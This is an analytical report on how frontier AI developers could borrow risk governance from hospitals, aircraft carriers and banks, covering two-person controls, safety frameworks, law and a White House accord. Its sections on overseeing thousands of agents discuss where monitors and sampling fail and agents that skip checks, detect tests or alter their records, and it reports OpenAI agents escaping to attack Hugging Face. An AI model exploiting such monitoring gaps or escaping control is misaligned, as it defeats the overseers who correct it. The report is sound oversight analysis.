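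Checking in pairs helped only experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63% to 83%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs did no better than individuals. These nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, which is the shirking that Sagan had assumed without data.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague led nurses to skip or rush checks. They also mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's work. A deckhand on an aircraft carrier could stop a landing because his superiors had promised not to punish him for it, and a junior checker may need the same promise.

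Precise instructions can make a second check much more effective. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, cites a 2010 simulation in which the second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that explicitly told her to check the patient's identity. An equally explicit instruction might have helped the crews at Minot.

### Whether pairs cheat less

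Laboratory experiments suggest that having a partner can make people more dishonest. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), the psychologists Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi asked one player to roll a die in private and report the number. A second player saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. Both earned money only if their reported numbers matched, and they earned more for higher numbers.

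Honest pairs would match one time in six. The pairs reported matches almost five times as often, and 48% more often than people who rolled and reported alone. They lied less when a match did not pay both players equally. Jan Schickora tested the four-eyes principle more directly in a 2011 bribery experiment and found that requiring two people to decide increased corruption.

Both experiments were very different from work at a missile base. The stakes were small, and no one could lose a career or go to prison. Weisel and Shalvi's players were also partners, and neither had the job of checking the other. The results still suggest that the second person should gain nothing if the action goes ahead, which is hard to arrange in a company where everyone holds shares.

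### Two-party control at AI developers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Its proposals include two-party control over access to weights. Anthropic had recommended two-party control for frontier developers the year before.

Requiring two people to agree mainly defends against a lone wrongdoer, such as a dishonest employee or an outsider with an employee's stolen password. Suppose an engineer needs two hours' access to a folder of model weights to repair a fault. The system chooses a colleague to review her request, and the folder stays locked until he approves it. He may also catch an honest mistake, such as a request for more access than the repair needs.

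Locking the folder that holds a model's weights does not fully protect them, because the developer's software loads them automatically whenever it runs the model. An engineer who could change that software without anyone else's approval could make it send a copy of the weights elsewhere. Changes to the software and to the approval system itself therefore also need a second approver.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that its internal access system could require several people to approve access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. But the security standard Anthropic was meeting did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, against whom a two-person rule should be most useful. In these self-descriptions, neither company said how often approvers refuse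 or whether anyone from outside has tried to get past this control.

Some developers also want two officers to approve a release. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, gave important decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. Requiring two approvals mainly helps catch errors of judgement, though it could also restrain a chief executive who wanted to release a model regardless of the danger. It offers little protection if both officers read the same flawed test report, or if one can dismiss the other. Outsiders can learn from a published policy that a company requires two approvals, but not whether either officer feels free to refuse.

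The effect also depends on which action needs two people. Suppose each officer would recognise a dangerous model 90% of the time, independently of the other. If either can block a release alone, the company stops 99% of dangerous models. If both must agree to block it, the company stops only 81%, fewer than if one officer decided alone.

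## Do these methods fit companies that build frontier AI?

Staff at a frontier AI developer often don't know what an error would look like, as a nurse checking a dose does, because nobody has yet seen the failures they most want to prevent. Todd La Porte, one of the researchers who studied aircraft carriers, subtitled a 1996 article on high-reliability organisations "unlikely, demanding and at risk". In a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), he cautioned that the findings on these organisations came mainly from three types, with only a few cases of each.

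### The conditions behind the good records

La Porte's chapter lists what these organisations had in common. Together with the field studies, it suggests five conditions a developer would need to meet: a technology its staff understand, agreement on what must never happen, money for spare capacity, long and stable operation, and strong outside watchers.

Carrier crews and reactor operators knew their equipment thoroughly. A carrier crew could look up how hard to brake an aircraft of a given weight. AI developers have no such tables, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds little stable scientific consensus on how to make models safe. For example, developers may be able to prevent a model from learning a complex scientific subject by removing it from the training data, but this does not reliably remove a simple tendency such as toxic language.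 Techniques that make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge work in most situations, but a determined attacker can easily restore that knowledge.

The organisations La Porte described could usually get enough money to prevent failure, because both their staff and the public agreed that it would be terrible and also valued the work. Frontier developers largely agree on which dangers to worry about, such as help with biological weapons. But Ziosi and colleagues found that at some companies a model that crosses the limit must not be released, while at others it triggers stricter safeguards. The limits also usually describe what a model can do, which is harder to agree about than an event everyone would recognise, such as a meltdown at a nuclear plant, because competent people can disagree about whether a test score means that a model is dangerous.

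Developers come closest to meeting the condition about money, as Anthropic's billion-dollar plan for embedded evaluation suggests. Time is scarcer, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition pushes AI companies to improve their models at the expense of thorough safety work. The carriers had an advantage here too because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, the researchers watched them in peacetime, when a crew could easily delay an aircraft or send it elsewhere. Nobody knows how well the same habits would have held up in a war, and a developer racing its rivals has less room to wait than those carriers did.

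Long, stable operation is the condition that developers are furthest from meeting. The crew of the *Enterprise* adjusted the same kind of machinery about a million times, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days and each can do things the last one could not. Diane Vaughan's chapter in the NASA collection describes how NASA treated the space shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was experimental. Its design kept changing and flight conditions were unpredictable, so many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Engineers who saw anomalies all the time had no easy way to tell that the damaged seals and the falling foam were more serious. A developer whose models always do a few strange things likewise has no easy way to tell which ones are serious.

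Outside watchers also need timely information they can trust, and La Porte adds that someone must be responsible for providing it. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. OpenAI's embedded assessors have better publication rights, but OpenAI still decides what they can see. Outsiders know least about how companies decide to use a new model internally before releasing it.

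Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Within a year or two, a company could set aside more time and a government could require inspectors, but neither can mandate more mature science.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have tried hardest to copy high-reliability organisations. Many American hospitals held daily safety meetings, encouraged nurses to speak up and trained staff in the five habits that Weick and his colleagues described. They often judged the results by counting serious safety events, in which care falls short of the expected standard and a patient suffers more than minor, temporary harm.

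Several hospitals reported large drops in their event rates. At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, the rate dropped from 0.9 to 0.3 events per 10,000 patient days, adjusted for outpatient work. At Nationwide Children's Hospital, also in Ohio, it dropped from 1.15 to 0.19. Genesis Health System, in Iowa, reported reaching zero over nine years.

A 2019 evidence review by researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest hospital system, found that programmes with several parts that ran for at least two years were associated with fewer serious safety events and better staff ratings of safety culture. But the researchers rated the evidence as weak because each programme had been evaluated in only one study, of fair quality.

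Most such studies compare a hospital with its own past, and a hospital can improve for reasons unrelated to the programme. Managers often start a safety programme after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The events are also rare enough that a few lucky months can lower the rate noticeably. A hospital with 100,000 patient days a year and a rate of 0.9 per 10,000 has only nine events a year. Staff who want the number to fall may also help decide which cases fell short of the expected standard. Hospitals whose programmes achieved nothing are less likely to publish their results.

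An English programme to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Intensive care units joined in groups between 2009 and 2011, and the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of catheter use. But the rate did not fall any faster after staff received the programme's training, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care declined at the same time. The researchers concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health service.

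The Safer Patients Initiative tried to strengthen whole hospitals. Researchers compared the first four British hospitals to take part with 18 that did not. The four improved more in how often staff monitored vital signs and on one measure of staff attitudes, but they did no better than the 18 on most other measures.

The American programmes may well have made hospitals safer by applying lessons from aircraft carriers, but the studies cannot show how much of the improvement came from those lessons. AI developers would find it even harder to tell, since they have no equivalent of a count of harmed patients. They may also have less time. Genesis took most of a decade, and a developer working at the current pace would release about thirty models in that time.

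### Research and operations

Supporters of applying these methods to AI draw the opposite conclusion from the technology's immaturity. In *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that good organisation matters more when a technology is poorly understood and unreliable. They accept Perrow's view that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and want developers to keep small accidents from becoming catastrophes. They see high-reliability organisations as a partial model for this.

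One of their examples comes from OpenAI, where researchers were training an early language model to write text that people liked. While tidying the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model earned more for text that people disliked. By morning it was producing sexually explicit text. According to OpenAI's 2019 paper on the experiment, the researchers were asleep, and the people rating the model's output throughout the run had no way to stop it. The paper suggests giving raters something like the cord that workers at Toyota's factories pull to halt the assembly line. Sailors on an aircraft carrier's deck already had the authority to stop a landing. Such a fix would not require anyone to understand how the model worked, which is a good argument for borrowing at least some practices from high-reliability organisations.

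Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made a related argument in a 2018 paper, *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*. He was concerned mainly with organisations that use AI for dangerous work, such as police forces. He argued that the AI system and the people using it must together work as a high-reliability organisation, and that the system should monitor both its own behaviour and theirs for anomalies and near misses. If the people cannot reach that standard, he argued, they should not use the system for high-risk work. This would make organisational quality a condition of deployment, which is a much stronger requirement than asking a company to improve its culture.

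The main objection is that these practices come from operations, whereas frontier developers do research. A deck crew tries to repeat the same task safely and finds out within seconds if it has failed. A research team tries new things, and may not find out for months that it has made a model slightly more inclined to deceive people. If the result is a catastrophe, the team may not get a second attempt. Using a checklist also requires someone to have already worked out what to check.

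In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, Boin and Schulman (2008) made a similar objection to the *Columbia* investigation, which had measured NASA against high-reliability organisations. They concluded that NASA's human spaceflight programme had never been such an organisation and could not become one. Operators at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which Schulman had studied, could shut down the reactor if they met conditions they did not understand, but NASA could not fly astronauts into space without accepting such conditions. Boin and Schulman thought NASA should be judged as a "reliability-seeking" organisation, which keeps trying to become safer without expecting a nearly perfect record, and that description would suit an AI developer too.

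People who work on AI safety have argued about this in online forums, where several sceptics worry more about false confidence than wasted effort. They argue that if a company adopts expensive procedures designed for another industry, many of them will make no sense there. Staff will start to skip those, and may then get used to skipping the sensible ones too. Others doubt that developers should defer to expertise, because the person who knows most about building a model may have given little thought to how someone could abuse it. Some suggest looking instead at how manufacturers design and test new aircraft, or at laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

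A reasonable reply to the sceptics is that a developer does more than research. Its staff also guard model weights, approve access, run the service customers use and respond to attacks.

| Work at a developer | How often staff do it | When a mistake is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Approving access to model weights | Daily | Within days, if someone reviews the logs |
| Blocking and investigating misuse | Constantly | Within hours or weeks |
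| Testing a new model for dangerous abilities | Every few months | Possibly only after the model has caused harm |
| Training a model more capable than any before it | Once per model | Unknown |

The first two activities resemble the work of an air traffic control centre or a bank's payments department. Staff repeat them often enough to learn from mistakes, and can practise for emergencies. Testing and training are much closer to what NASA did. A developer could therefore borrow heavily from these methods for departments that do the first two activities, and more cautiously for those that do testing and training.

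Dangerous research also depends on routine work. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Organizational Risks* attributes the leak to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next started the machinery without knowing it was missing. Preventing the leak would have required no new science. Much the same failure destroyed Piper Alpha nine years later.

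Developers can also organise their work so that errors are easier to contain. Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides of the debate about accidents for treating tight coupling as a fixed property of a whole industry, when engineers choose much of it. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors, with strict rules for passing an aircraft from one to the next. Similarly, a developer can release a model to a few customers first and keep the ability to withdraw it. It loses that ability if it publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

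Kierans and colleagues describe three positions in the debate over legal liability for AI, which borrows from the same industries. Some writers would transfer whole systems of control to AI with minor changes. Others have tried particular methods from aviation and medical devices, and found that they reveal hazards in AI but must be combined with continuous monitoring. A third group, which includes Kierans and colleagues, would match each tool to the kind of harm it handles best. The third position fits the evidence from hospitals and spaceflight better than the first. Their example from nuclear power also shows the danger of copying the form of a control system. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking what researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge".

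### What a chief risk officer could measure

An AI developer's chief risk officer has no equivalent of a bank's loan records, and usually no numerical risk limit like those for nuclear plants. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator, which regards a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, it expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

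Most AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which trigger stricter rules once a model can do certain things. These thresholds leave out much of what determines the danger, such as how many criminals want to misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

The expert estimates that Campos and colleagues recommend can produce a very wide range of expected damage. In an invented example, experts think that between 10 and 100 criminal groups a year will try to use a model for a certain kind of attack, that 1% to 10% of them will succeed because of its help, and that each success will cost the victims between $1 million and $10 million. The expected damage is $100,000 a year if all the low estimates are right and $100 million if all the high ones are. A chief risk officer who reported only the middle of that range, about $3 million, would make the estimate look more precise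 to the board than it is.

The estimates can still help with some decisions. A filter that halves the criminals' success rate would prevent between $50,000 and $50 million in damage a year. If it costs $40,000, the company should buy it whichever expert is right. If it costs $5 million, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and the officer should tell the board so. Planners for floods and climate change extend this reasoning by testing each option against many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

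A company may find it easier to judge whether a new model is more dangerous than its last one or a competitor's. Developers increasingly rely on this comparison, known as marginal risk, but the baseline changes over time. If a company accepts any model that is no more than 20% riskier than its predecessor, five releases in a row can pass and leave the risk about two and a half times as high (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). A chief risk officer can guard against this by always reporting a comparison with a fixed earlier model as well.

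Testing can set an upper limit on some risks, but that limit is rarely low. If a model behaves properly in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even this estimate holds only if the trials resemble real use. After foam struck *Columbia*, engineers at Boeing estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which had been calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. According to the NASA collection, they did not know the model's limitations, partly because they could not see how the computer did the calculation. An AI developer that applies last year's test to this year's model may be making the same mistake. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to leave a safety margin for such errors, but Ziosi and colleagues found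 that many did not.

The safeguards are easier to measure. A chief risk officer can plant fake attacks and count how many the monitors catch, or time how long staff take to shut down a misbehaving system. The officer can also report how many tests departed from the written method, how many anomalies remain unexplained, and how many repairs are overdue. Directors could use these figures to check whether the company does what it claims, although none of them gives the probability of a catastrophe. Several of the disasters described earlier followed years in which similar figures were poor.

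### Thirty thousand agents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Risk officers and auditors have traditionally overseen people, who work at a human pace, worry about their careers and can be called into a meeting. Agents do much of the same work but differ from people in these ways.

The most obvious difficulty is the volume of activity to review. Suppose that each of the 30,000 agents does one thing an hour that deserves a second look, and that a person needs two minutes to check it. The company would need 1,000 reviewers on duty day and night. If it checked a random 1% instead, ten would be enough. They would have a 95% chance of noticing a fault that occurs 300 times, but only a 1% chance of noticing one that occurs once. So sampling works well for frequent faults and poorly for a single disastrous act,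 such as copying the model's weights to an outside server.

A company can have another AI system read everything and pass suspicious cases to people. But if this monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it will send 300 false alarms an hour, enough to keep all ten reviewers busy. People who see mostly false alarms soon pay less attention, which *Organizational Risks* calls alarm fatigue. The monitor may also share the agents' blind spots, particularly if the company built both from the same model. This is Sagan's common-cause problem again, and thousands of copies of one model are unlikely to disagree as usefully as the departments at Diablo Canyon did.

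Familiar incentives do not apply to AI agents either. A board can protect an auditor's pay or promise a sailor that he will not be punished for a false alarm, but neither has an obvious equivalent for an agent. Training comes closest, and it can go wrong much as a badly designed bonus does. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to skip a check that slows it down. Ziosi and colleagues add that most tests still examine one model in isolation, so they reveal little about how agents behave in groups.

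Auditors can also read a record of nearly everything an AI agent did, and can often restart it from the same point with one detail changed to see whether it would do the same again. Auditors at Société Générale could not test a trader this way. The method is less useful if the agent can tell it is being tested or can alter its own records.

Someone must also answer for the agents' work. According to Kierans and colleagues, the American aviation regulator's plan for AI calls for a clear distinction between human and automated responsibilities. A developer could apply this by making a named employee responsible for each agent, but an employee with 100 agents will approve a lot of work without reading it. The Texas City supervisor initialled unfinished tests even though he had far less to keep track of. Kierans and colleagues also warn that developers may use their most advanced models internally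 to help build the next ones, with less and less human oversight.

Reducing how much anyone has to watch would probably work better. Ziosi and colleagues summarise safety standards from other industries, which rank removing a hazard by design above adding a guard, and a guard above a written instruction. For an agent, that means withholding access to the internet, to model weights or to the monitoring system unless its task requires it. Such barriers can fail, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so two people would still need to approve a few actions: moving weights, granting new permissions, changing the monitors and starting a large training run. If the company keeps that list short, the approvers have time to read what they sign. The chief risk officer could also tell the board how many agents can do something irreversible without a person's consent, a figure that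 doesn't require guessing at probabilities.

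## What AI developers have set up and what rules require

Few frontier AI developers have publicly named an officer who would give the board such a figure. Most have created bodies of their own design, such as OpenAI's advisory group of senior staff and Anthropic's trust. Developers divide the work of a bank's risk committee, chief risk officer and internal auditors among these bodies in different ways, and usually leave some of it unassigned.

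### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example of a board risk committee at a frontier developer. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He is a director of the Foundation but not of the company, though he may observe the company's board meetings and see the information its board receives about safety decisions. According to Fortune (2025), these rights are set out in a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in which OpenAI also promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. At the time, the committee had three other members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had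 led US Cyber Command.

The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He can judge a technical report for himself, which few bank directors could do before the financial crisis. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

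Accounts of the committee's powers differ slightly. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. If a committee can reverse decisions but doesn't have to approve them, it may not learn of a release in time to stop it.

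The campaign also points out that the committee's sole duty is to the nonprofit's mission, and that directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests in these decisions. That duty would give directors good reason to refuse a release that was profitable for the company but too dangerous for everyone else.

The Safety Advisory Group works at a lower level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments who oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. Staff send the group one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group resembles a second line that can object but not veto, because OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, may accept whatever risk remains, and may decide without the group.

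OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in the summer of 2026, but the extent of the change is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), which added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts could be partly right, since a team can formally continue to exist after its senior members have moved elsewhere.

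Jain's reporting line is less certain. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an account of an internal memo in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the safety department is under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, reportedly argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say earlier in a model's development. That is a real advantage, and Zhivitskaya's bank made the same case for putting risk managers on the trading floor. But one executive would then be responsible both for producing new models and for the people who challenge them.

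These arrangements may soon change again. In August OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Anthropic

Anthropic gives an officer the role that OpenAI gives to a committee. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy, made sure it had enough resources, and decided together with the chief executive whether to train or release a model. Employees could report violations to this officer anonymously. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board.

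*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear whether Anthropic's officer belonged to the first line or the second. Unlike a bank's chief risk officer, who objects to other people's decisions, Anthropic's officer helps to make them. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who understood the models but was also one of the people building them.

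Anthropic's other unusual body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority of the directors. Under the policy, the trustees also received reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, and Anthropic had to consult them before changing the policy. They therefore have more power over who runs Anthropic than over any particular release. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

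Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy and received the same reports, but the policy did not make a particular board committee responsible for risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as the bodies that applied it. The company has said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, co-chaired the second, so senior insiders ran both. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced the three names with "appropriate governance function".

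The councils may still meet as before, but an outsider can no longer tell from the framework who decides. According to Google DeepMind (2025), however, the same version gave more detail about how the company judges whether a risk is acceptable. An update in April 2026 added a new capability level for the company to track.

| Body | Who serves | Main powers | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
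| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the Foundation | Reviews safety decisions and demands reports; the board can reverse decisions | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Senior OpenAI staff | Recommends safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One executive | Decides on training and release with the chief executive | Shares decisions with the board and the trust |
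| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who own no shares | Elects directors, receives reports, advises on policy | No one day to day; shareholders can change its terms by a large majority |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Senior staff | Reviewed plans for models with dangerous abilities, under version 2.0 | Not published |

Meta and xAI have published less. Meta's framework mentions a decision-making leadership team but gives few details. In its framework, xAI promises to review its own compliance regularly and to protect employees who report violations, including those who warn government agencies about an imminent threat to the public.

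The arrangements most like a bank's are in the frameworks of companies that are not at the frontier. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. G42, in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them seems to be responsible for getting a model finished. But companies with less capable models give up less by making strict promises, because they may never have to keep them.

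### Grading the published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of these promises. Researchers at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies, mostly as they stood in late 2025, against 65 criteria taken from the risk management proposal by Campos and colleagues. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met in full. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them for consistency, and the group published its reasons for all 780 scores.

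Risk governance was one of four equally weighted groups of criteria. The median score in that group was 20%, and no company reached 50%. The table gives the scores most relevant to the structures discussed here.

| Company | Risk governance overall | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
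| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |

No company scored above 25% on more than one of the three bank structures. Only OpenAI and Naver did so for a board risk committee, only Anthropic for an executive risk officer, and only Microsoft for internal audit. Microsoft's score was based on a statement that its framework was subject to the company's ordinary internal audit, and the researchers could not tell whether those auditors would examine the risks from AI or only check procedures. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit.

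A company that copied the best promise on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between that score and the median was wider than in the other three groups of criteria. SaferAI's researchers suggest that developers could already borrow governance from older industries, while nobody has yet found good ways to measure AI risks. This supports Schuett's point about using what already exists, though it concerns only what companies could promise, not whether the promises would make anyone safer.

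The scores measure published text, which can differ from practice in either direction. Alphabet employs internal auditors, but Google DeepMind scored only 10% because its framework barely mentions any. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The researchers also scored whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was, so a committee that deferred to the chief executive could score as well as one that challenged the chief executive's decisions.

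SaferAI was not entirely neutral. Its staff had largely written the standard they graded against, and they had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which also considers safety research and other evidence, placed Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI's grades are also becoming outdated, as they do not cover Anthropic's February 2026 policy or Google DeepMind's April update.

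The researchers compared two companies' commitments before and after a revision and found that both had weakened some of them. xAI's draft of February 2025 promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but the August version replaced this with a statement that the company "may" give qualified outsiders unedited versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows the company to justify a release partly by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. Neither company clearly explained these changes.

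### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring what banks have. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under Commitment 8 of the code, a developer has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the management of severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the system works. These correspond closely to the roles of the board and the three lines.

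The code also describes an arrangement that the European Commission will presume to be good enough, to the extent that it suits the risks of the company's models. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk. The executives who run research and products own the risks they create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and may not also run research or products. Someone such as a chief audit executive provides assurance, supported by an internal audit team or its equivalent and outside help where appropriate.

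The third condition could be awkward for OpenAI, which signed the code. If the Turkish report is right, the executive who oversees its safety staff is also responsible for research, so OpenAI would need to give the monitoring role to someone else or show that its own arrangement works equally well. On 28 May, OpenAI introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026).

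In the code, "another suitable independent body" could mean an outside trust or a council of employees. Commitment 8 does not specify who may dismiss the chief risk officer or the head of internal audit, and the evidence on banks and auditors suggests that such details could matter more than their titles. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means.

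California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company chooses what that governance is. A developer could therefore comply without a risk committee, a chief risk officer or internal auditors, provided it did not claim to have them.

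The law's most specific governance rule concerns whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, send each person who reports one a monthly update, and share the reports and the company's responses with directors and senior officers at least quarterly. This gives the board some information that managers have not selected, though managers may still write the company's responses.

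In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's yearly revenue was running at about $40 billion in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat, so the maximum fine for one violation is about 13 minutes of revenue. Under the AI Act, the maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a company of that size. SaferAI's researchers say it is unclear what would count as a violation in California. The California rule could also discourage ambitious promises, since a promise to test models every month is much easier to break than a promise to test them "as appropriate".

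New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's model in requiring a published framework and leaving the internal structure to the company. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which California's law does not require. If those audits check only whether a company has followed its own framework, they will have the same weakness as compliance reviews.

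Older laws may matter as much as these new ones. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company days later.

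Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had described the attack as a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, developers will have a strong reason to check that their public statements about oversight are true, which an internal audit team could do.

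### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which the National Law Review compares to those that banks, hospitals and manufacturers already use. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying them out, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

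| Layer | Nearest equivalent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | First line | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix problems | Internal audit, if the team is independent of executives | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
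| An independent external auditor or evaluator | External audit | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Board risk committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Some companies already do part of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers sandboxes (sealed computing environments) for models in research, close monitoring of models that staff use internally, and protection against misuse of released models. These are first-layer controls, and the other layers cover who checks that they work.

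The second layer is the hardest to classify. As Infosecurity Magazine describes the text, the board committee receives reports from the teams running the controls and from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the internal team is meant to be an internal audit function. But the published descriptions include no requirement that the team be independent of the executives whose controls it checks. If it reports to the head of research, it will be a second-line function at best.

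The accord also does not call for a chief risk officer. It provides for people who run the controls and people who check them afterwards, but nobody whose job is to object before a decision is made. Anthropic already has an officer who takes part in such decisions, and the European code calls for an executive to monitor them. A company that wanted to satisfy both the code and the accord would therefore probably need all three lines.

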